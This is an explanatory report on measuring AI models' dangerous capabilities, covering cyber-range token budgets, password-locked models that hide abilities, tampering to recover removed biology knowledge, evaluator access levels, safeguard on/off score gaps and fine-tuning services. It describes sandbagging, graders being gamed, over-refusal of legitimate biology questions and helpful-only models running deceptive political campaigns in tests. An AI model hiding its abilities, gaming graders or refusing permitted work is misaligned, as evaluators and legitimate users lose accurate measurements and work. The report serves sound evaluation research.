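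*The Last Ones* is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Newer models also got further on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. AISI later reported that no model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

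A failed run can also be weak evidence about the ability it was meant to test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's *Cooling Tower* range, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version of the model later completed both ranges.

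The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. AISI's *80% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best recent models on its narrow cyber tasks, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if AISI used the task suite it described in May 2026, whose longest task took 12 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If a tester gave a hosted model 2.5 million tokens and a downloaded copy 50 million, the budget alone could produce a sevenfold difference in their measured time horizons.

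More tokens do not always raise scores. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget, and AISI cites results from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggesting that the gains may not hold for all software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. This also suits a comparison of access styles, because scores at low budgets are more relevant to a casual chat user and scores at high budgets to a well-funded group.

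### Models that hide their abilities behind a password

A low score does not show that an ordinary model lacks an ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The training set combined two kinds of example:

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

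The researchers used a model with a hidden ability that it shows only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would find. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. They could measure the elicitation gap because the score with the password gave them a known target.

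The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For most tasks, they imitated a weak model with 1 billion parameters. To make sure only the right password worked, the researchers put wrong passwords in 80% of the weak examples. They also kept the problems for locking, unlocking and final testing separate.

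For supervised fine-tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on correct solutions, mostly from GPT-4 or from the benchmark itself. On tasks with long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

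Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 512 examples from a single area, such as one branch of mathematics, and tested it on the others. Performance usually rose as high as it did after training on examples from every area, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on code could unlock mathematics, and vice versa. This happened even when each area had its own password, though those locks were weaker from the start. A tester without examples of a dangerous task might therefore still unlock it by training on a harmless one, at least if the same mechanism suppresses both.

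Supervised fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code-explanation task, the locked model fell short even with good reference explanations. It reached the target only with examples from the strong model it had learned to imitate, which a real tester wouldn't have.

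Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no correct examples. In one version, *expert iteration*, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors, provided the weak behaviour occasionally succeeded. It recovered less mathematical ability when the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter model, which rarely found a correct solution to reward. When the locked model was imitating random text, it produced no successful answers to reinforce. Training first on mediocre examples and then with rewards often gave good results in fewer steps.

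Skills locked this way may be easier to draw out than skills hidden in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues added the locks to finished models by fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes. To check whether this mattered, they trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock built in from the start. Those models took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. The hidden skill was also one the model had just practised, which may have made it easier to recover. And because the weak behaviour imitated the strong model, it may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point than a real model would.

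In a later test, described in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead started with models from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They used eight removal methods. The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice biology test correctly, while the treated versions scored between 24% and 32%.

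The best prompt-based test raised those scores to only 27–39%. The best test that altered the weights or the model's internal activity reached 57–71% on seven of the eight versions. The eighth stayed at 36%, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these versions no longer had the knowledge. The gap between prompting and altering the model may be even larger for someone using only a chat window, because some of the prompt-based tests used the model's internals to find the prompts.

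### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

A higher score after fine-tuning can mean that the training revealed an ability the model already had or that it taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability when it gives good answers to typical prompts, and *possesses* it when some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate like a professional but could not include a whole dictionary.

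If the model had the ability before fine-tuning, a chat user may eventually find a prompt that brings it out, so the ability also counts towards the risk of chat access. An ability that the model learned from fine-tuning is available only to people who can fine-tune the model themselves or get a copy from someone who has.

The amount of training data helps show whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or drew out one it already had. Four solved problems are too few to teach programming, so when they restore most of a model's coding performance, the ability was almost certainly there already. Transfer between topics is better evidence. If examples from one branch of biology improve answers about facts in another branch that the examples never mention, the training probably didn't teach those facts.

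A stronger experiment would give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the ability. Let L₀ and L₁ be the scores of the model under test before and after training, and N₀ and N₁ the scores of the comparison model. The revealed part of the gain is then approximately

(L₁ − L₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

In an invented example, both models score 20% before training. After training on the same 50 examples, the tested model scores 60% and the comparison model 28%. About 8 points of the tested model's 40-point gain would then come from learning new material, and 32 from revealing ability it already had. The estimate assumes that both models learn new material equally fast, so they should have the same size and design and share as much earlier training as possible. Usually only the developer of a commercial model could make such a comparison model.

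A control with useless training data is also worthwhile, because it shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from disturbing the lock with any training at all. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, performance rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Good examples had a much larger effect.

Che and colleagues' results are harder to classify because some of their fine-tuning used biology papers, which could have retaught the model part of the material as well as uncovering knowledge that remained. Either way, their scores show what a person with training access could obtain from the model.

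Expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning, can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so a quick rise in its score suggests a hidden ability. A long training run with a lot of computing power may build a new ability. Password-locked models can't show how much such a run would add, or how much tools or scaffolds would.

### What outside evaluators need

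An outside evaluator can use only the methods the developer permits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before it. The levels combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. The table matches them to the methods above.

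| Method | What the evaluator needs | Lowest level that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and worked examples | Queries before release, a helpful-only version, the model's visible reasoning, and the option to switch filters off | AL1 |
| The evaluator's own tools and scaffold | Queries, plus time to build the software | AL1 |
| The developer's tools and scaffold | Tool configurations; the scaffold's design | AL2 for the tools, AL3 for the scaffold |
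| Repeated attempts and large token budgets | Queries in large numbers, plus time | AL1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on the evaluator's own data, without filtering | AL2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually a loss function of the evaluator's choice | AL3 |
| Changes to internal activity | Full access to the model's activations and gradients | AL3 |

Charnock and colleagues do not list reinforcement learning by name, so the table places it according to their description of what AL3 permits. An evaluator with AL2 could still use expert iteration, which only requires sampling answers, scoring them and fine-tuning on the best. AL2 also lets evaluators change how the model samples answers and see the probabilities it assigns to them, which can give a precise estimate from fewer runs.

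Evaluators can get less access than even the lowest level provides. AL1 and AL2 both allow at least 20 business days, the period listed as appropriate for most model evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. A week is also little time to collect good examples, fine-tune a model on them and find out why the first attempt failed.

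An evaluator with AL1 access can test what people might do through chat or a sampling API, but cannot measure what a fine-tuning service adds. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users will have it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's deeper access on a closed model. Anyone with the hardware has that access to an open-weight model from the day of release, but tests run after release come too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

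## The same hosted model with its safeguards on and off

An evaluator who can switch a model's safeguards off can run the same tasks with and without them. If the weights, prompts, tools and token budget stay the same, so does the model's ability, and any difference between the two scores comes from refusals and filters.

The size of that difference depends on more than how often the safeguards step in. Let q be the share of tasks on which they block the model, A the success rate on those tasks when the model answers, and F the success rate on the same tasks with whatever the user gets instead. The two versions do equally well on all other tasks, so

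Y(off) − Y(on) = q(A − F)

F is zero if a benchmark counts every refusal as a failure. It is higher if the user can use a search engine instead, or if the provider passes the blocked request to a weaker model. An overall loss of 5 points could therefore mean a drop of 50 points on a tenth of the tasks or 10 points on half of them.

Developers make the unsafeguarded version either by training or configuring a helpful-only model, which may change the weights, or by running the same weights behind looser filters for approved customers. The second method gives a cleaner comparison, but it measures only the effect of loosening the filters, because both versions keep any refusals the developer trained into the weights.

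### Two tiers of one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. At launch, on September 1, 2026, Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists already relaxed the biology safeguards. The equivalent programme for security professionals was due to include Mythos 5.1 later.

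Fable 5.1's cyber filter has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. F is then Opus 4.8's success rate, which may be well above zero.

Anthropic gives separate scores for the two tiers on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in science and engineering. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with the same software and the same maximum thinking effort. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error and could still be partly chance. The filters are the most likely cause, since some of the tasks involve computational biology. These are legitimate tasks, so the gap measures lost performance for ordinary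 users and provides little evidence about attackers. For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the card's summary table lists 42% with 45% in brackets. The second figure could be Mythos 5's score or the 44.5% that the public leaderboard gives for Fable 5.

Anthropic published offensive cyber scores only for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In a test based on known Firefox 147 crashes, it produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it did so in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic did not report scores for Fable 5.1 because that model's filters fired consistently on all these tests, which made its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In the formula, q is 1 and the safeguarded score equals F.

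Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same reasoning and reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. The filters therefore remove a large capability on benchmarks. A real attacker's requests might be less open than a benchmark's, which would lower q. However, outside testers who spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 did not get a working exploit from that model alone.

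Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, a model already on sale. This is a claim about marginal risk, and the uplift over having no AI at all could still be considerable.

OpenAI also restricts cyber access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework, so the company strengthened its protections. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model is limited to defensive work such as secure code review, and that trusted users in a programme called Daybreak will eventually get broader access. The article gives one score per test: 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both of which test turning known flaws into exploits. Because the general release blocks exploit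 creation, these scores probably come from a less restricted version and should not be taken as what a member of the public would get.

The same problem can affect leaderboards. Anthropic warns that its ExploitBench results, obtained with all safeguards off, may not be comparable with public entries for other companies' models, which were tested under normal conditions. In a ranking that mixes the two, safeguards can lower some models' scores but not others'.

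### Helpful-only and released versions

In one evaluation, Anthropic had helpful-only versions of four models each carry out a deceptive political campaign lasting several weeks in a simulated social media environment. Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 in a voter suppression scenario and 28.5 in one about inflaming social divisions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.5 and 22.0. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

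All four released models therefore look the same by refusal rate, although their scores with refusals removed differ by up to 11 points. Mythos 5.1 scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to measure higher capability. Claude simulated the campaign's targets, so the test measures how well a model can organise a campaign but not whether people would believe it.

The biology results are less useful for comparing the model with and without safeguards. Several of the automated scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, because refusals were lowering the results. The card gives only one score per test, such as 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Without a matching score for the released model, readers can't calculate how much refusals lowered the scores.

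Even if the scores had matched, the comparison would not have isolated the effect of the safeguards. The helpful-only snapshot came from an earlier point in training and still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some faults, such as overconfident plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, which suggests that training a model not to refuse can also change its other behavior.

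In a simpler comparison, Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, with and without its chat site's system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before each conversation). The production filters were off in both cases. The table includes these results.

| Test | Safeguards off or looser | Safeguards on | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | Filters and fallback model |
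| Firefox 147, full exploits | 98.0% | No score; Anthropic expects Opus 4.8's level | Filters and fallback model |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 222 of 410 runs | No score; same expectation | Filters and fallback model |
| Voter suppression campaign, out of 32 | 29.5 | Refused | Refusal training |
| Social division campaign, out of 32 | 28.5 | Refused | Refusal training |
| Harmful requests, share of harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% | System prompt |
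| Harmless requests, share refused | 0% | 0.34% | System prompt |

Only the first row gives two scores for success at a task. The last two rows describe how the model responds, and a model that responds harmlessly may still be able to do the task. Mythos 5.1 keeps its trained refusals even with the looser safeguards. It declined 90.3% of malicious requests in a separate coding test, but the exploit benchmarks evidently did not trigger these refusals.

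### How Mahato divided the credit

Switching off all the safeguards in a multi-layered system shows their joint effect but not which layer produced it. Mahato's study of biology assistants separates the layers in three steps, and it doesn't count a request as blocked by a later filter if the provider has already refused it.

1. The question goes to a hosted model, which either refuses or writes a draft answer. A refusal is final, because no later filter can reverse it.
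2. A separate filter reads the question, the draft or both. It assigns a score from 0 to 1 and chooses to allow the answer, add a warning, redact it or refuse. Everything except "allow" counts as an intervention.
3. The system applies the filter's action only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the user gets the original draft. Mahato set the threshold as low as possible while keeping interventions on legitimate questions within a budget of 20%, with a margin for statistical error.

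*Selectivity*, S, is the share of dual-use questions that meet an intervention minus the share of matched harmless questions that do. With P = 1 for a provider refusal and D = 1 for an intervention by the later filter, it splits into two parts:

S = S(provider) + ΔS(filter)

S(provider) = mean of P on dual-use questions − mean of P on harmless questions

ΔS(filter) = mean of (1 − P)D on dual-use questions − mean of (1 − P)D on harmless questions

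The provider's selectivity of 55.3 points in Mahato's main test came from Claude Opus 4.5, which refused all 47 dual-use questions and 21 of the 47 matched harmless ones (44.7%). The later filters could not improve on that figure because no dual-use draft reached them. The word-pattern filter changed nothing, while a Gemini model acting as moderator lowered selectivity by intervening on two more harmless questions. Its valid verdicts on Opus drafts were all "allow", so those two interventions apparently came from malformed output, which the study counted as an intervention.

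Mahato then tried both configurations on 104 new pairs of questions. Opus 4.5 alone refused 92 of the questions marked for refusal and 31 of their harmless partners, a selectivity of 58.7 points. The word-pattern filter added about 3 points this time, and the Gemini moderator again worsened the results. Neither configuration kept refusals of harmless questions within the 20% limit. The provider's refusals fell mostly on the questions marked for refusal, but they also blocked many harmless ones.

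These results count actions, and a "redact" label does not show which information was left in the answer, so Mahato tested whether AI graders could detect the difference. Three families of grader made 7,200 judgments on answers that had been edited in known ways. They identified the direction of the change in only 36.1% to 59.4% of cases, far below the 90% that the study required. In a follow-up, asking about one criterion at a time and using a ranked scale helped, but the original test still failed. Mahato therefore did not claim that the safeguards had removed dangerous content. Mahato also did not claim a reduction in real biological risk, because the study did not measure human ability or any outcome outside the benchmarks.

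### The cost to legitimate users

A later filter can add interventions but cannot undo the provider's refusals, so legitimate users will face at least those refusals. On 181 biology questions that their dataset labels legitimate, Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. No filter setting could bring either Claude model within a 20% limit on refusals of legitimate questions. The labels still await human review, so some of the refusals may be defensible. The difference between the companies' models does not depend on the labels, because all four received the same questions.

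The safeguards also disrupt some kinds of harmless work more than others. With Opus 4.5, the word-pattern filter intervened on none of 107 ordinary laboratory questions but on 44.7% of the harmless questions matched to dual-use ones. A biologist working far from sensitive topics might never notice the safeguards, while a colleague working on pathogens could lose nearly half of the answers.

Anthropic's refusal rates for harmless requests, 0% and 0.34%, look much better, but they cover 16 general policy areas and leave out the production filters. Anthropic says it accepted some false alarms from Fable 5.1's cyber filters in exchange for a wider safety margin. It expects far fewer false alarms than with Fable 5, but more than with Claude Opus 5. For example, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more common among attackers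 but also has innocent uses. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi described the range of biology questions that sent Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically broad.

The safeguards' effect can look large or small depending on whether a report counts runs or turns. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on rebuilding programs, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. Neither figure measures how much worse the finished programs were.

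Another of Anthropic's tests, Toolathlon, covers office work and other everyday tasks. Of 324 trials with Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 handled all or part of 11, and the filters ended four more, which counted as failures. Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% on the whole test without filters, slightly above Fable 5.1's 77.8%, so the handovers probably lowered Fable 5.1's score very little. The four terminated trials probably lowered it more, by up to 1.2 points.

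### Why a refusal rate does not measure uplift

q is the refusal rate in the formula at the start of this section. Uplift also depends on A and F, so a researcher who reports only q can go wrong in two ways.

If a search engine or an older model would do just as well, F equals A, and blocking every request may remove nothing the user needed. A refusal can also include much of the answer. In Anthropic's tests on harmful requests, the model sometimes declined the explicit question and then gave related procedural detail. One of Mahato's early results suggests that a filter can look highly selective on one measure and withhold little on another. A Claude model moderating Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a selectivity of 59.6 points on matched questions. On a separate set of hazardous-knowledge questions, the same filter reduced the share of correct answers that got through by only 5 points. The two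 sets contain different questions, so the figures are not a direct test.

Even with safeguards off, a model's answers don't always help. The people who tested helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons scenarios rated its usefulness very differently. Two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic's science fellows produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. Reviewers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward.

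Removing refusals from a model gives an expert and a novice the same answers, but may not give them the same uplift. Measuring the difference in uplift requires trials with people. Some trials have included a group using a helpful-only model, and in some, novices reported little difficulty with the safeguards.

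## What fine-tuning on a provider's servers adds

Fine-tuning can change a model's underlying ability as well as its refusals, whereas switching off refusals alone leaves that ability unchanged. In secure fine-tuning, the provider can check both the training data and the fine-tuned model.

### A job from start to finish

OpenAI documents the process in detail, although it is winding the service down. A job has five steps.

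1. The customer collects examples of the task, sets some aside for testing and uploads the rest. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.
2. When the job starts, OpenAI runs the data through an automated screen. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, large files take longer, but customers can reuse a file that has passed.
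3. OpenAI trains a copy of the model and saves versions of it along the way. An earlier version may work better if the final one has memorised its examples.
4. OpenAI tests the copy in 13 categories of unsafe content, such as violence, hate and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, it blocks the copy from use.
5. The customer receives a private name for the copy and sends prompts to it like any other hosted model.

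A small fine-tuning job is quick. In a sample record that OpenAI publishes, a supervised job with ten passes over a tiny file finishes about 15 minutes after the customer creates it.

The test in step 4 checks for unacceptable answers. It does not measure how capable the copy has become, and none of the 13 categories is specifically about biology or cybersecurity. A copy that had become much better at virology could pass, as long as it didn't give too many unacceptable answers.

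Many hosted services train only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, but states that full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, can produce higher quality. Google offers both methods for open models such as Llama 3.1. It uses adapters for reinforcement fine-tuning of its own Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Someone with downloaded weights and enough hardware can always choose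 full fine-tuning.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example answers. For each prompt x and answer y, training reduces

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. This works well for teaching a format, a set of labels or the vocabulary of a profession. It can also teach facts contained in the examples, but mistakes in the examples get taught too. Microsoft, which sells tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, advises most customers to start with this method, using 50 to 100 examples for a first test and at least 500 for a finished product.

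*Preference fine-tuning* uses pairs of answers, a better one (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻). The usual method is direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is the original model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the copy close to the original. The loss falls as the copy favours the better answer more than the original did. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends the method for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone. Training on the pairs teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, so it is a poor way to teach a skill that neither answer demonstrates.

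*Reinforcement fine-tuning* needs a grader instead of example answers. The service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the copy of the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward is for choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review) and half is for the explanation, so the right label with an explanation graded 0.75 earns 0.875.

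Like expert iteration, this method needs an occasional success to reward. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero. OpenAI accordingly warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. The grader also has to be hard to exploit, because the model may learn to score well without doing the task.

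Providers disagree about where reinforcement fine-tuning is useful. In an April update on Foundry, Microsoft (2026) advises against it for style or tone, while Google lists creative writing as a use if the reward function is well designed. Both recommend it for reasoning tasks.

### Which models customers can tune

Two surveys differ on which OpenAI models customers can fine-tune. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives GPT-5 as its example of fine-tuning through an API. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed three GPT-4.1 models for supervised tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. OpenAI's documentation matches the institute's list and does not include GPT-5, so the institute's list was correct for ordinary customers. The GPT-5 example may refer to a limited trial at Microsoft, since an unofficial copy of Microsoft's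 *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists GPT-5 as a private preview that some subscriptions might not have.

OpenAI then began closing the service, on a timetable given in its *Deprecations* page. From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run a tuning job could not start one. From July 2, neither could organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Since o4-mini was the only model it offered for reinforcement tuning, that part of the service was due to end more than two months before the rest.

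Google expanded tuning access over the same period, making supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Three Gemini 4 models also became generally available that month, but their release notes do not mention tuning.

| Service | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement tuning | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
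| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family; GPT-4o for images | o4-mini | Closed to new customers in May; no new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families; Phi, Llama and Mistral models | o4-mini | More regions for o4-mini in April; GPT-4.1 family listed for retirement on October 14 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash added in November |
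| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Nova, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Claude 3 Haiku | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Twelve open-weight models added to SageMaker, a sister service, in March |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, through Tinker | Inkling, with the user's own training loop | Inkling released in July |

Microsoft's retirement date comes from its model schedule and may have changed. In February, Microsoft extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). The Amazon entries come from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is the only Anthropic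 model on Bedrock's tuning list.

The closed models that customers can tune are mostly older or smaller than those they can chat with, so tuning can improve a model without giving users more capability than they already have. Suppose an older model scores 30% on a task with good prompts and 45% after tuning, while the company's newest model scores 50% with prompts alone. Tuning adds 15 points to the older model, but a user who can already chat with the newest one gains nothing from it.

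### Prompting against tuning on ordinary tasks

OpenAI lists four advantages of fine-tuning over prompting alone. A customer can supply more examples than fit in one request, write shorter prompts, keep private data out of each request, and train a small model to do a job that would cost too much with a large one. Only the first is mainly about what the model can do, while the others are about cost, speed and privacy. OpenAI also notes that prompting alone may be enough.

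The published gains can still be large. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in one example, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Nova Micro, a small model, from 41.4% to about 97%. Amazon mentions sorting requests to an airline's reservation system as one use for this kind of tuning. On a task like that, much of the gain can come from learning which labels the customer uses, and a better prompt might have supplied some of that information.

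Amazon's headline claim for reinforcement tuning is harder to interpret. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) reports an average gain over base models. If the 66% is a relative gain, a model that started at 30% would reach about 50%, while one that started at 50% would reach 83%. Amazon also sells the service, and both of its figures are comparisons with a base model that may not have had the best possible prompt.

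Microsoft's advice to customers would make the test fairer. It recommends running the base model on 10 to 100 examples before training, and trying different system prompts to get the best performance. OpenAI also recommends setting aside test data that the model never sees in training. A researcher who did both could be much more confident that any remaining difference between the base and tuned models came from fine-tuning.

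The 2025 study of an agent's tone of voice, which also found that OpenAI's tuning service offered limited controls, tuned both a small open-weight model and hosted OpenAI models to speak in a conversational style. Tuning outperformed prompting. This is good evidence that both hosted and open tuning can change how a model talks, but it is little evidence about whether either can make a model better at medicine or chemistry, where a fluent answer may be wrong.

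OpenAI recommends reinforcement tuning for medical diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law, and Microsoft recommends it for mathematics, chemistry and physics. These recommendations are plausible because experts can agree on many of the answers, but they are not measurements of how much tuning improves performance. Experts also disagree on many questions in law and medicine. OpenAI advises customers to check first whether experts working independently reach the same answer.

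Tuning can also produce a large gain without adding to what the public can already do. In *distillation*, a customer collects good answers from a large model and uses them to train a smaller one. For example, OpenAI suggests training GPT-4.1 mini on answers from GPT-4.1. The small model's score may rise a great deal, but the customer mostly gains a lower price, because anyone with access to the large model could already get answers of that quality.

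### What it costs, and how hosted tuning differs from open tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is cheap. Microsoft's prices start at $1.70 per million input tokens. At that rate, training with three passes over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2.55, if Microsoft charges for every pass. Preparing 500 good examples will usually cost far more.

Reinforcement tuning costs more because it requires generating and grading many answers. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reported a price of $100 per hour of training, with a 50% discount for customers who shared their data with OpenAI. In a sample log from OpenAI, one of 20 steps takes about 12 minutes. At that rate, the whole job would take just over four hours and cost about $400, plus the cost of any OpenAI model used as a grader. Using the tuned model can also cost more. From Gemini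 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price.

The price of a fine-tuning service doesn't show how well it trains a model. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that there were no standard benchmarks for fine-tuning services and that a provider might save money by accepting somewhat worse results. A disappointing score could therefore be due to the model, the customer's data or the provider's training software.

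Microsoft offers both kinds of tuning. Its serverless option includes OpenAI's models and requires no hardware quota, but has fewer training settings. Its managed option gives customers more control and a wider range of models, but excludes OpenAI's and requires customers to supply their own virtual machines. Comparing results from the two would mix the effect of control over training with the effect of the model.

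Open-weight models that hosted services can fine-tune allow a better experiment. Amazon's SageMaker can fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can also download. A researcher could give two teams the same weights, examples and test questions, and have one team use SageMaker while the other uses its own processors. Any difference in results would come from the training methods available, the provider's rules and the teams' skill. To separate these, the second team could first repeat the hosted job with the same settings, then use methods that SageMaker does not offer.

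### How far this carries over to dangerous tasks

There is little published evidence on how much fine-tuning adds to a model's dangerous capabilities when the provider's checks are in place. Providers' guides describe data screening and content tests, but don't report how well a fine-tuned model performs on dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines ranks fine-tuning services above prompting for misuse, which is a reasonable judgement but not a measurement.

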